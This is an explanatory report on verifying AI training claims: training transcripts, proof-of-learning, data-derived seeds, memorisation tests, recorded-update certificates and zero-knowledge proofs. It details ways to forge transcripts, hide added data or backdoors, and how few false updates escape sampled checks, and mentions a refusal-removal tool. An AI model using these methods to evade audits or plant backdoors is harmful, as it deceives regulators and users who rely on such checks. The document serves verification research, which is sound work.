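# Checking how an AI model was trained when its trainer will not cooperate

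## What training records and behavioural tests each require of the trainer

Training verification means checking claims about how an AI model was made: which data it was trained on, in what order, how much computing the training took, and whether it began as someone else's model. The trainer is the person or organisation that produced the model. The assessor is anyone who has to decide what to believe about it, such as a regulator, a buyer, a researcher or a platform that hosts models. The trainer holds the training records and decides who sees them, but anyone who can run the model can observe its behaviour.

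Assessors have mostly relied on the trainer's reputation. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that customers and regulators trust well-known companies not to lie about their data, and that this trust has to cover more and more providers as the ability to build models spreads. It is hardest to extend to a trainer that no institution supervises and that has no reputation to lose.

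### How training produces weights

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. They start out random, and a number called the seed determines which random values they take. The trainer then feeds in text in batches, measures how badly the model predicts each next fragment of text (a token), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In its simplest form, one step is

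*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η ∇*L*(*w*ₜ; *B*ₜ)

where *w*ₜ stands for the weights after *t* steps, *B*ₜ for the batch, *L* for the error and η for the size of the step. From time to time the trainer saves a copy of the weights, a checkpoint. One of the test runs by Choi and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights. It took 18,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints make up the training transcript. Trainers who publish a model usually publish only the last set of weights.

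The final weights equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the small changes made during training. Different sets of changes can give the same sum, just as 60 and 40 add up to 100 and so do 70 and 30. Researchers who study machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a model, have made this idea precise. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines two data sets as "forgeable" for a given model if a trainer could feasibly reach the same weights from either one, allowing a small error at each step. The forger works batch by batch. Each step depends only on the batch's combined effect on the weights, so the forger looks for other data with nearly the same combined effect and records that data in the log instead. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that if each data set can stand in for the other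 with no error, then both lead to exactly the same set of possible models from the same starting point.

Exact forgery is rarer in practice than that proof might suggest. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites earlier work in which tiny rounding errors grew during training until exact replication became infeasible. It also shows, for linear regression and one-layer networks, that the set of data a forger could use shrinks roughly in proportion to the error allowed. But these limits apply only when the trainer must present a step-by-step log. A trainer who publishes only the final weights can claim to have used any data set.

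Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that the same code and data, run twice, can also give different weights, so a trainer who publishes all of the code and data has still not proved that they produced the model. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to hardware noise. They add that a government that audited developers by rerunning whole training runs would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. An assessor therefore needs the intermediate records, which normally only the trainer has.

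### Trainers outside institutional oversight

Some trainers release models under an assumed name. Developers had been using a model called HungerG on two coding platforms, OpenCode and Qoder, without being told its maker, design or size, and it had reached OpenCode's weekly top three, according to City News Service's *StepFun Claims 'HungerG' Ahead of Flagship AI Model Launch*. StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, claimed it on 30 November 2026. Larger firms do the same. Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* names ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba among the companies that launched models in 2026 without at first taking credit. All of these trainers had a commercial reason to come forward eventually, but a trainer without one can stay hidden.

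Other trainers are known but out of a given regulator's reach. Z.ai, a Beijing company, tested its GLM-5.3-Flash model anonymously in August 2026 under the name Ox Alpha. The model processed about 23 trillion tokens in six days on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, before Z.ai confirmed the model was its own and published the weights (News Anyway, *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records*, 2026). Z.ai is a listed company and answers to authorities in China and Hong Kong. A regulator in another country can write to it but has no inspectors in Beijing.

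Training can also run on pooled machines. The start-up Prime Intellect did part of the computation for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, on machines that outside contributors connected over the internet. Prime Intellect coordinated that project, but if volunteers pooled their machines without a central company, each might hold only part of the records, and nobody might have them all.

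The last group, and surely the largest, is people who alter models they have downloaded. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, a site that redistributes open models, lists a user's version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with "Heretic" in its name. Heretic is a public tool for removing a model's trained refusals. Whoever made that version could at best document the alteration, since the records of the original training belong to Alibaba.

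### Model cards are unverified claims

Most published models come with a model card, a page where the publisher describes the model, its intended uses and how it was made. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) write in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that readers have to take the card at face value, because nothing stops the publisher from lying. They add that cards usually detail intended uses, evaluation and risks but are often vaguer about the training data, its preprocessing and the hardware. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, gives the size of the training data as 30 trillion tokens. That may well be right, but outsiders have no way to count them.

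In the autumn of 2026, an anonymous account, burner22, posted *numbat* on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. The model card described the upload as a checkpoint from an unfinished Anthropic training run, with about 14 trillion parameters. As evidence that the model was real, the card stated that file sizes agreed with the index, the number formats decoded correctly, and every block of weights was "internally consistent". The page recorded 5,846 downloads in a month. Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, a Vietnamese news report, later described the upload as a fake. It said that anyone could regenerate the weights from the file names, so they were most likely random numbers. Random numbers in correctly made files would pass every consistency check on the card. Outsiders were able to expose the fake because they had the files.

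Digital signatures help with the narrower problem of checking whether an uploaded file came from the owner of a particular cryptographic key. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite surveys that put the share of signed models on Hugging Face below 2%. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that trainers also sign a record tied to the exact file, covering the data versions, code, software environment, settings, seeds, type of chip, and start and end times of the run. A signed record is harder to swap or deny later, though a trainer can still sign a false one. Trainers rarely sign such records at present.

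### The asymmetry between records and tests

A proof of training is evidence that lets an assessor check how a set of weights was produced. The trainer has to help produce it, often from before training starts. Without some constraint on the run, a trainer can easily write a false transcript of it. Choi and colleagues give the example of a trainer who declares that training began at the final weights. They propose that the trainer compute the random seed from the data set, which fixes the data before the first step. Aguirre and Millet describe a prototype that uses a security chip in the server to bind a run's inputs to its outputs, so the trainer has to choose a suitable machine beforehand. In 2024 the prototype worked only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A trainer who decides to cooperate a year after the run can offer only the records it kept.

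Trainers usually refuse because they want to keep information secret. A zero-knowledge proof would in principle remove that reason, because it shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the trainer must still compute the proof, and in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no system that could do this for a large model at reasonable cost.

Behavioural testing, which means judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs, requires access to the model but no training records. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, whoever has a copy keeps that access permanently, even if the trainer deletes the original page. Pirate Face's download links work only while somebody is still sharing the file, although the site advertises that they "can never be taken down". Hardware is the more practical obstacle. At one byte per weight,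 the 320 billion parameters of GLM-5.3-Flash fill 320 gigabytes of memory, which requires several data-centre chips, though an assessor can rent those by the hour.

A trainer's refusal to cooperate does not prevent anyone from testing an open-weight model's behaviour, but it blocks most of the inquiry into how the model was trained. Behavioural tests cannot fully replace that inquiry. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an image model that produced pictures of SpongeBob although its makers had kept the character out of the training data, so even an output that seems to point to particular training data may not reveal what the model learned from. Tests also cover only the inputs that somebody tried, so they can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input meets a secret condition.

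A lineage test, which is a statistical test of whether one model derives from another, can sometimes recover part of a model's history without the trainer. Developers tried to answer the same question informally while Ox Alpha was still anonymous. According to International Business Times' *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access*, they found that it split text into tokens almost exactly as Z.ai's GLM models do, with 30 matches out of 30 in one analysis, and that it returned the same error code, 1214. Others guessed that the model was Microsoft's, according to NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*, but Z.ai confirmed the GLM guess. The clues pointed to a family of models but gave no information about the training data, and the error code came from the serving software rather than the weights.

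### Where testing also needs permission

The asymmetry weakens once the weights are closed. Outsiders then have at most black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs, and the host sets the terms. HungerG's weights were closed. StepFun also kept the weights of its successor, Step 5, closed at release in December 2026 and promised to publish them later, according to *StepFun выпустила ИИ-модель Step 5 с 600 млрд параметров* (2026), a Russian news report. A host can also restrict what testers ask. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 passed a broad range of biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. An outsider's test of Fable's biology knowledge would therefore have partly measured Opus.

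In that case the substitution was public knowledge, but customers of a hosted model generally cannot confirm which model answered, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The host has to run it, using about 72 times the normal computation per chip, so the tester again needs the host's cooperation. The proof also does not show how the model was trained.

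When a model is not publicly available, behavioural tests depend on the trainer's consent, just as training records do. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to cybersecurity firms, as Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos*, so everyone else had to rely on what the company and those firms reported. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot send it inputs unless the company lets them.

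The table shows who must cooperate for each kind of evidence. Computing records are cloud bills or logs of chip or electricity use, and someone other than the trainer may hold them.

| Evidence | Who must cooperate | When | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, such as a model card | The trainer | At any time, even long after training | What the trainer claims |
| Training transcript | The trainer, who hands over data, code and checkpoints | From before the first step until the check | That the declared data and settings probably produced the weights; small additions can escape notice |
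| Zero-knowledge proof | The trainer, who computes the proof | During the run, or afterwards from complete records | That a stated training process produced the weights, with the data kept secret; not yet practical for large models |
| Lineage test | Nobody, if the weights are public; otherwise the host | At any time after release | Probable descent from a known model |
| Behavioural test | Nobody, if the weights are public; otherwise the host | For as long as access lasts | How the model responds to the inputs tried |
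| Computing records | The cloud or data-centre operator, or the trainer if it owns the machines | During the run, when the operator keeps the logs | That a computation of a certain size took place, and when; not what data it used |

### A hospital and an unknown trainer

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes on its own computers, so the notes never leave the building. The most promising candidate is an open-weight model from a group nobody there has heard of. The group has released the weights and a short model card, in which it describes the training data as licensed medical text. It has published no training records: no data, code, checkpoints or commitment (a cryptographic digest, published at the time of training, that would fix the data without revealing them).

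The hospital can download the model, keep it for good, and test it on as many invented patient notes as its staff have time to mark. But it cannot tell from the weights whether the line about licensed text is true, or whether somebody also trained the model on something else, so it has to ask the group for the transcript.

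## Checking a training transcript

Suppose the group that trained the hospital's model agrees to hand over its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The hospital, or a specialist it hires, then has to decide whether these records describe the run that produced the downloaded weights. It can compare the last checkpoint with the published file in minutes, but a dishonest trainer would make sure those matched. Checking the earlier records is harder, because repeating the whole run would cost as much as the group spent. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to expose a false record by checking only a small part of the work.

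### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses ownership disputes in which a thief copies a model's weights and claims to have trained it. The real trainer needs evidence against this claim, and only the real trainer has the path from the random starting weights to the finished model.

During the run, the trainer logs a copy of the weights every *k* steps, the list of data points in each batch, a digest of those data points, and settings such as the step size. A digest is a short string that a hash function computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the assessor can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents a thief from copying the log and claiming to have published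 it first. The data can stay private until a dispute arises, because the assessor can then use the digests to check whether the trainer has swapped any of it.

The assessor first examines the starting weights. Training programs draw these at random from a known distribution, and a standard statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) can show whether each layer's weights look like they came from it. Without that test, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random draw. A trainer who started from an existing model must also supply a proof for that model, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust.

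Next, the assessor measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and re-runs only the stretches with the largest moves in each pass through the data. Genuine updates tend to be small, but a forger who wants to save computation has to move the weights a long way in few steps, so errors are easiest to see in the large moves. The recomputed weights never match exactly because of hardware noise, so the assessor accepts any result within a tolerance set beforehand for the particular model, hardware and checkpoint interval.

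Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training. Other researchers soon forged records that passed the re-running check. Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025) that this weakness was still unfixed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud had already proposed a remedy, but it restricts how the trainer may set up the run.

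### Trainers who hide their own data

A regulator who wants to know what data went into a model has a harder problem than a court that has to identify who stole one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives two reasons. A thief has at most the final weights and the training data, without the order in which the data was used, while a trainer with something to hide has the complete true record and can edit it. A thief also gains little from a forgery that costs more than honest training, but a trainer might willingly pay double to conceal a forbidden run. The trainer could also report one long run as several short ones, passing off the final weights of each as the initial weights of the next.

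Shavit thinks the assessor has an advantage because the trainer has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests will follow. The assessor can therefore keep some of the tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

Choi and colleagues turned the regulator's problem into a definition. A valid proof of training data is a procedure with two properties:

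- If the trainer reports the true data, the assessor accepts the transcript with high probability.
- If the trainer reports different data, the assessor rejects the transcript with high probability, whatever feasible computation the trainer used to forge it.

To meet the definition, a scheme has to stop the trainer from finding a second data set that would produce the same weights through honest training, and it has to detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced. Choi and colleagues offer tests that worked against the forgeries they tried, but they do not prove that their methods meet the definition.

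An accurate transcript can also describe a different model from the one deployed. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) describes a developer who passes the check with one model, trains it further on private data, and deploys the result. If the model is open-weight, the assessor can rule this out by comparing files. If it is hosted, the paper suggests that the cloud provider compare digests of the weights. If the developer owns the machines, the paper suggests comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to words on unusual inputs.

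### A seed computed from the data

The remedy that Choi and colleagues propose begins before the first training step. The trainer computes a digest of every data point, joins the digests together, adds a freely chosen number *r*, and computes a digest of the whole:

*s* = *H*( *H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r* )

Here *H* is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the data points and ∘ means joining strings end to end. Public random-number generators use the resulting seed, *s*, to produce the starting weights and the order in which the model will see the data. The trainer sets aside the last points in that order as a validation set, which the model never trains on. Because the seed determines the order, the trainer cannot hand-pick these points. An honest trainer can change the number *r* to repeat an experiment with a different seed.

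A forger who works batch by batch has to know the current weights to choose data that will push them in the desired direction. Under this rule, the trainer has to finalize all the data before any weights exist. If the trainer later changes one character of one document, the seed changes, and the new seed gives an unrelated data order that will not match the saved checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues argue informally that a trainer would need an impossible number of attempts to find a seed that happened to lead to the desired final weights, because large networks can end up with a huge number of different final weights. They acknowledge exceptions such as linear models, which end up with nearly the same weights from any start, so the rule gives no protection for them.

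### The memorisation score

The assessor now needs a cheap way to tell whether a checkpoint fits the declared order. Choi and colleagues use a score that compares the model's error on one data point with its error on text it has never seen:

*M*(*d*, *w*) = (average loss on the validation set) − (loss on *d*)

Loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces. A passage's score is the average validation loss minus the loss on that passage, both measured with the same weights *w*. If the average validation loss is 3.0 and the loss on the passage is 2.8, the passage scores 0.2.

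Before the model trains on a passage, the passage is unseen text, so scores average about zero. Training on the passage lowers its loss more than that of comparable unseen text. This advantage gradually fades as later batches move the weights in other directions. The average score for a segment (the data trained on between two checkpoints) should therefore jump at the checkpoint saved right after that segment.

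Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and in three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The pattern was clearer in larger models, and a sample of 1% of the data, or sometimes 0.1%, was enough to show it. It was weaker towards the end of training, when the steps get smaller. By then, the scores for trained and unseen text overlapped almost completely in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, but still differed in the model with a billion.

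To test the order, the assessor computes how much the score of each sampled passage rose between two checkpoints and finds the median rise. If the declared order is false, about half the passages from the declared segment will lie above the median, as with coin tosses. A random order would put 65 or more out of 100 passages above the median only about 0.2% of the time.

These tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. For each segment, the assessor computes losses on a 1% sample of the declared data at two checkpoints, on a validation sample, and on a sample from the whole training set. That makes 4% as many loss calculations as the run had data points, and each takes about a third of the computation of a training step. The 1.3% excludes re-running segments, and re-running one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run would add another 5.6%.

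### Re-running selected segments

Re-running is still the strongest test, and the assessor uses it mainly on suspicious segments: those where the data do not fit the next checkpoint, the weights moved unusually far, or the validation loss jumped. The assessor also re-runs a few segments at random, because a trainer who added secret data to every segment would have made them all abnormal in the same way, and none would stand out.

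For each chosen segment, the assessor starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and measures the distance between the result and the reported checkpoint. Dividing this by the average of their distances from the earlier checkpoint gives a relative error, which the assessor can compare with the error between repeated honest runs. The assessor needs hardware similar to the trainer's, which may be expensive, or impossible to buy if the trainer designs its own chips.

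### Kinds of false transcript

Choi and colleagues forged several kinds of transcript. In a gluing attack, the trainer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another to hide the data the second run used early on. Choi and colleagues tested this by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, and the checkpoints after it showed no sign of having memorised the data segments before it.

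A forger can avoid the jump by filling the gap with invented checkpoints, each a weighted average of the checkpoints at either end. Choi and colleagues did this from the fifth checkpoint onward, choosing the averages so that the validation loss exactly matched that of an honest run. But no training took place between these checkpoints, so the usual jumps in memorisation were missing. They repeated the attack on the billion-parameter Pythia model with the same result.

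A trainer may also declare data that the model never saw, for instance to claim safety training that did not happen. The assessor can estimate an upper limit on the share of a declared segment that was left out of training. To do this, the assessor counts the declared passages whose scores rise as little as those of the lowest 10% of unseen passages. Few passages that the model has just trained on rise so little. If 5% of the declared passages do, at most about half of the segment can be unseen, because a fully unseen segment would have about 10%. In GPT-2, this limit was close to zero for honest segments and clearly higher even when Choi and colleagues left out only 5% of the data. The method did not work on the smallest Pythia model, where honest segments also gave high limits.

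Secretly added data are the hardest to find. The assessor cannot compute scores for passages the trainer has not declared, and the memorisation test showed no difference. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more text consisting of computer code to one GPT-2 segment. In both cases the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and re-running the segment on the declared data gave a result outside the range of honest repeats. A trainer could hide the unusual movement by also dropping some declared data, but the test for missing data might then reveal this.

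### What these tests miss

The assessor would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, because the weights would seem to change normally and the assessor would probably not choose those segments to re-run. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot yet find copyright violations or backdoors. This is a serious gap for the hospital, since a trainer can plant a backdoor with a small number of examples. A trainer could also edit the weights slightly by hand, or disguise a large change by secretly using smaller steps for a while.

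The method also does not cover reinforcement learning. There the model learns from its own scored attempts, so most of the data do not exist until the run starts, and the trainer cannot hash them beforehand. Shavit had encountered the same problem. If new data arrive in large batches, the trainer can compute a new seed for each batch, but that does not help when every step depends on what the model has just produced.

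Finally, the assessor sees all the data, code and weights. Shavit suggests running the check on a group of machines that both sides trust, with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge methods are meant to remove the need for disclosure altogether.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs on the trainer's machines, records every update as it happens, and immediately re-computes a few of them. The trainer gets a certificate that an assessor can check on one ordinary processor core, without repeating any training.

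The certificate is a chain of records. The first one contains digests of the starting weights and of the code that performs one update. That code has to be a closed program of limited size, because otherwise the trainer could hide training data inside it. The recording program then handles each update as follows:

1. It records a fingerprint of the current weights, a digest of the optimiser state (running averages that many training methods keep alongside the weights), and digests of the batch.
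2. The trainer performs the update, and the program records the new fingerprint and the new optimiser digest.
3. The program computes a pseudo-random number from these entries and the previous record. At the setting Liu and Sharma tested, the number selects 1% of updates for replay.
4. For a selected update, the program repeats the calculation from the declared data and code and compares the results.
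5. It signs the record, which includes a digest of the one before, and discards the signing key.

The program chooses which updates to replay only after it has recorded the result, so the trainer cannot know in advance which updates will be checked and cheat on the others. The links between records prevent anyone from removing or altering an update later.

Hashing all of a model's billions of weights at every update would be slow, so Liu and Sharma use a projection. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the product. Many different sets of weights have the same product, so some changes to the weights leave the hash unchanged. However, Liu and Sharma prove that such a change cannot be confined to a few weights. If the narrow matrix has 100 columns, the change must alter at least 101 weights in every row it touches. The assessor can also apply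 the projection to the published weights and look for the result in the chain. A match ties the published file to the training run.

An assessor can also use the batch digests to check whether a given passage above a minimum length occurs in the declared data. The hospital could use them to check that its test notes were not among the training texts, although a reworded copy would not match.

Liu and Sharma tested models of up to 2.02 billion weights. At that size, with 1% of updates replayed, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens on two chips, far less than a full training run. The program almost always detected when they replaced, added or removed training sequences in the amounts that earlier researchers considered enough to poison a model.

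The certificate also depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the trainer cannot imitate the recording program, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the chain. The program runs on hardware that the trainer controls, so Liu and Sharma scramble its code to protect the signing keys. They did not commission a professional security audit, but they gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false certificate. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence that a trainer with months to work and full control of the machine would also fail. A zero-knowledge system could replace the scrambled program, but the speeds above are for the scrambled version.

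The assessor also has to issue a one-time number for each run and count an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise a trainer could start again whenever a replay exposed something. The assessor also needs the starting weights, because the certificate covers only the training that followed. If a trainer fine-tunes a model that already contains a backdoor, the certificate will be valid even though the backdoor is still there.

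### How many false updates a 1% check catches

Suppose the program replays each update with probability 1%, independently of the others, and recognises every false update that it replays. A single false update then escapes with probability 0.99, and *k* of them all escape with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The table gives the result for 1% and for two higher rates.

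| False updates | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 459 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In a run of 18,000 updates, like the GPT-2 test, 459 updates are about 2.6% of the total. A trainer who added undeclared data to that many updates would almost certainly fail the check.

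The chance of detection depends on the number of false updates, not on how much data they contain. One batch in the GPT-2 run held about half a million tokens, so a trainer who packed undeclared text into ten batches could use nearly five million tokens and would escape detection nine times out of ten. Liu and Sharma spread their insertions evenly over the run, which gives the replay the most chances to find one. Ten updates may be too few to plant a lasting backdoor, but their experiments do not establish this. A higher replay rate would make detection more likely but would require repeating more of the computation.

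The formula also simplifies the bound that Liu and Sharma prove. Under their assumptions, it is correct when a false update changes the optimiser state, because the replay compares that state in full. Ordinary training on undeclared data would usually change it. But a trainer might alter only the weights, without changing the projection. The replay could then detect the change only by comparing one randomly chosen weight, so the proven chance of detection is 1% multiplied by the share of weights that changed. If 101 weights out of 2.02 billion changed, the chance is about one in two billion per false update.

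Such a change may be hard to exploit in practice. Liu and Sharma took a finished model with 100 million weights and tried to change its behaviour on chosen texts without affecting the projection. Small rounding differences revealed every attempt they report. This suggests that tampering with a finished model is hard to hide, but they did not run the same attack on updates during training.

### Why a proof cannot be made afterwards

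All of these schemes require the trainer to do something before or during the run. In the method of Choi and colleagues, the trainer has to compute the seed from the data before the first step. A trainer who used an ordinary seed cannot fix this later, because they would have to find a data set whose digests produce the seed already used. Training Witnesses requires the recording program to be running from the first update that the certificate covers. A timestamp that a trainer adds to an old log shows only that the log existed when the timestamp was added.

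Good records can still help an assessor after training has finished. EleutherAI had published Pythia's checkpoints and the exact order of its data, so Choi and colleagues could run their memorisation tests on existing models. The checkpoints fitted the declared order. But EleutherAI had not derived the seed from the data, so this result does not rule out a data set built to fit the checkpoints. Few people would suspect EleutherAI of that, but an assessor would have less reason to dismiss the possibility with an unknown trainer.

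A trainer could also repeat the entire run with the recording program switched on. This would cost as much as the first run, and hardware noise would normally lead to different weights, so the certificate would apply to a new model. Liu and Sharma got identical results with and without their program at the start of a small run on the same hardware. A trainer who preserved every setting and data point and got identical results for a whole run might be able to certify the old weights, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

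The hospital's group published no commitment when it trained its model. If it kept its checkpoints and data, a specialist can test them much as Choi and colleagues tested Pythia, and re-run a few segments of the training. If it kept only the final weights, it can no longer prove its claim about licensed medical text even if the claim is true, which limits what the hospital can infer from the lack of a proof.

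## Proofs that keep data and weights secret

If the group kept its records but will not give them to the hospital, it might say that the transcript contains trade secrets. The French developer Mistral has raised the same objection to disclosure rules. A competitor with the data, code and checkpoints could copy the model and the method. If the hospital then asks for a proof that hides all of this, the group might answer that producing one would take too much computation.

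With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer does not have to show the training records to anybody. An outside auditor bound to secrecy could examine them instead, but such audits are expensive and need specialists in both training and security, and the two sides may not know anyone they both trust.

### Proving one small update

Take a model with a single weight, *w* = 20, which makes a prediction by multiplying its input by the weight. The training example has the input *x* = 2 and the correct answer *y* = 90. With a step size of 0.1, one update goes like this:

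- prediction: *p* = *w* × *x* = 40
- error: *e* = *p* − *y* = −50
- gradient: *g* = *e* × *x* = −100
- new weight: *w*′ = *w* − 0.1 × *g* = 30

The trainer wants to show that the new weight follows from the old one by this rule, without revealing any of the numbers. It starts by committing to each number, mixing a fresh random number into each commitment. With a plain digest, the assessor could discover a number like 20 by computing the digests of all likely weights and looking for a match. To open a commitment later, the trainer reveals the committed number and the random one, and the assessor recomputes the commitment to check them.

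Many proof systems use commitments that anyone can add, subtract or multiply by a known number to get a commitment to the corresponding sum, difference or multiple. These operations are enough to check the error and the new weight. To check the error, the assessor combines the commitments to *p*, *y* and *e* into one commitment to *p* − *y* − *e*. The trainer opens only this combined commitment, which must contain zero.

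Multiplying two secret numbers takes more work. To prove that 40 = 20 × 2, the trainer picks two random masks, say 7 and 5, and uses the fact that

(20*c* + 7)(2*c* + 5) = 40*c*² + 114*c* + 35

for every value of *c*. It commits to 7, 5, 114 and 35, and only then does the assessor choose *c* at random. If *c* is 3, the two brackets equal 67 and 11, and the right-hand side equals 737. The assessor can build commitments to these three results from the ones it already has. The trainer opens them, and the assessor checks that 67 × 11 = 737.

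If the trainer had committed to a false product, the two sides would be different formulas and could agree for at most two values of *c*. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a huge prime number, often about 77 digits long. This gives a cheating trainer almost no chance of getting one of those values, and it lets the random masks hide the weight and the input completely. The trainer can also compute *c* from a digest of the commitments, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

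The assessor now knows that the new weight follows from the committed example, but not what the example is. The hospital would still have to take the group's word that the text was licensed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes committing to a list of sources and licences along with the data. But the trainer writes that list, so the hospital could rely on it only if the publishers had signed digests of the texts they licensed.

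Most of these proofs do not hide the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the method is built into the public procedure for checking the proof, and that it is often a trade secret too. A trainer that mainly wants to protect its method therefore still has some reason to refuse.

### Why proving every update is expensive

The example contained two multiplications of secret numbers. A language model with 7 billion weights performs about 10 trillion multiplications in one forward pass over 2,048 tokens, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass.

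Proof systems can check many multiplications together instead of using a separate challenge for each. Neural networks mostly compute long sums of products, and a method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* rounds of random challenges. The assessor can check a sum of a million terms in 20 rounds, but the trainer still has to process every term, which makes proofs slow to produce even though they are quick to check.

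Xia and colleagues give several more reasons why these proofs take so much computation and memory. GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use 256-bit numbers. For exponentials and similar functions, the trainer must prove that each result appears in a table of correct values. The trainer must also account for all the intermediate results, which take up far more memory than the model. One step of light fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight model needs about 2.9 terabytes in total, and fits on a single GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

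The first systems for neural networks could handle only small ones. *zkDL* (2023) introduced a specialized proof for ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented a system called Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* and tested it on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, using 16 images per update. Each update took about 15 minutes to prove. The finished proof was 1.63 megabytes and took an assessor 130 milliseconds to check, however many updates it covered.

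Proving the 18,000 updates of the GPT-2 run described earlier would take about six months at 15 minutes each. GPT-2 also has 12 times as many weights as VGG-11, and its batches were far larger. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that when a system proves each update, the trainer's work necessarily grows with the number of updates, and they look for a way to avoid this.

Proving fine-tuning takes much less computation, especially with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a system that proves individual LoRA steps while hiding the weights and the data. Using one GPU and inputs of 2,048 tokens, Xia and colleagues proved a step in 253 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model and 327 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model.

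For the smaller model, the proof took about 11,000 times as long as the step, which takes about a fortieth of a second. Proving a thousand such steps would take about 70 hours on one GPU, or roughly $140 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The assessor would need another 11 hours to check the proofs. This estimate does not include linking the steps into one proof, and larger batches would cost more.

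Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step, but the result is hard to compare because Xia and colleagues list the size of the model used as not reported. The software is also immature. Xia and colleagues found that the public code of zkLLM, a related system that proves a model's outputs, still accepted a proof after the weights had changed.

### A design for very large runs

No existing system comes close to proving the full training of a large language model. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed that the trainer record the whole run but prove only randomly chosen parts of it. Their design works as follows:

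1. Before training, the trainer publishes a digest that fixes the training method, the data set and the starting weights. The assessor picks random examples from the data set, and the trainer performs one update on them and proves it.
2. During training, the trainer's machines compute digests of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The trainer publishes these in a chain.
3. A device that belongs to the assessor, called a network tap, records digests of the traffic between the trainer's machines.
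4. Once the trainer can no longer change the chain, the assessor picks steps and individual numbers at random. The trainer repeats those steps from saved weights and proves that the chosen numbers are correct and match the published digests and, where they crossed the network, the recorded traffic.

Without the tap, all the evidence would come from the trainer, who could invent a consistent set of digests for a computation that never happened. Inspectors might also use taps to look for undeclared training.

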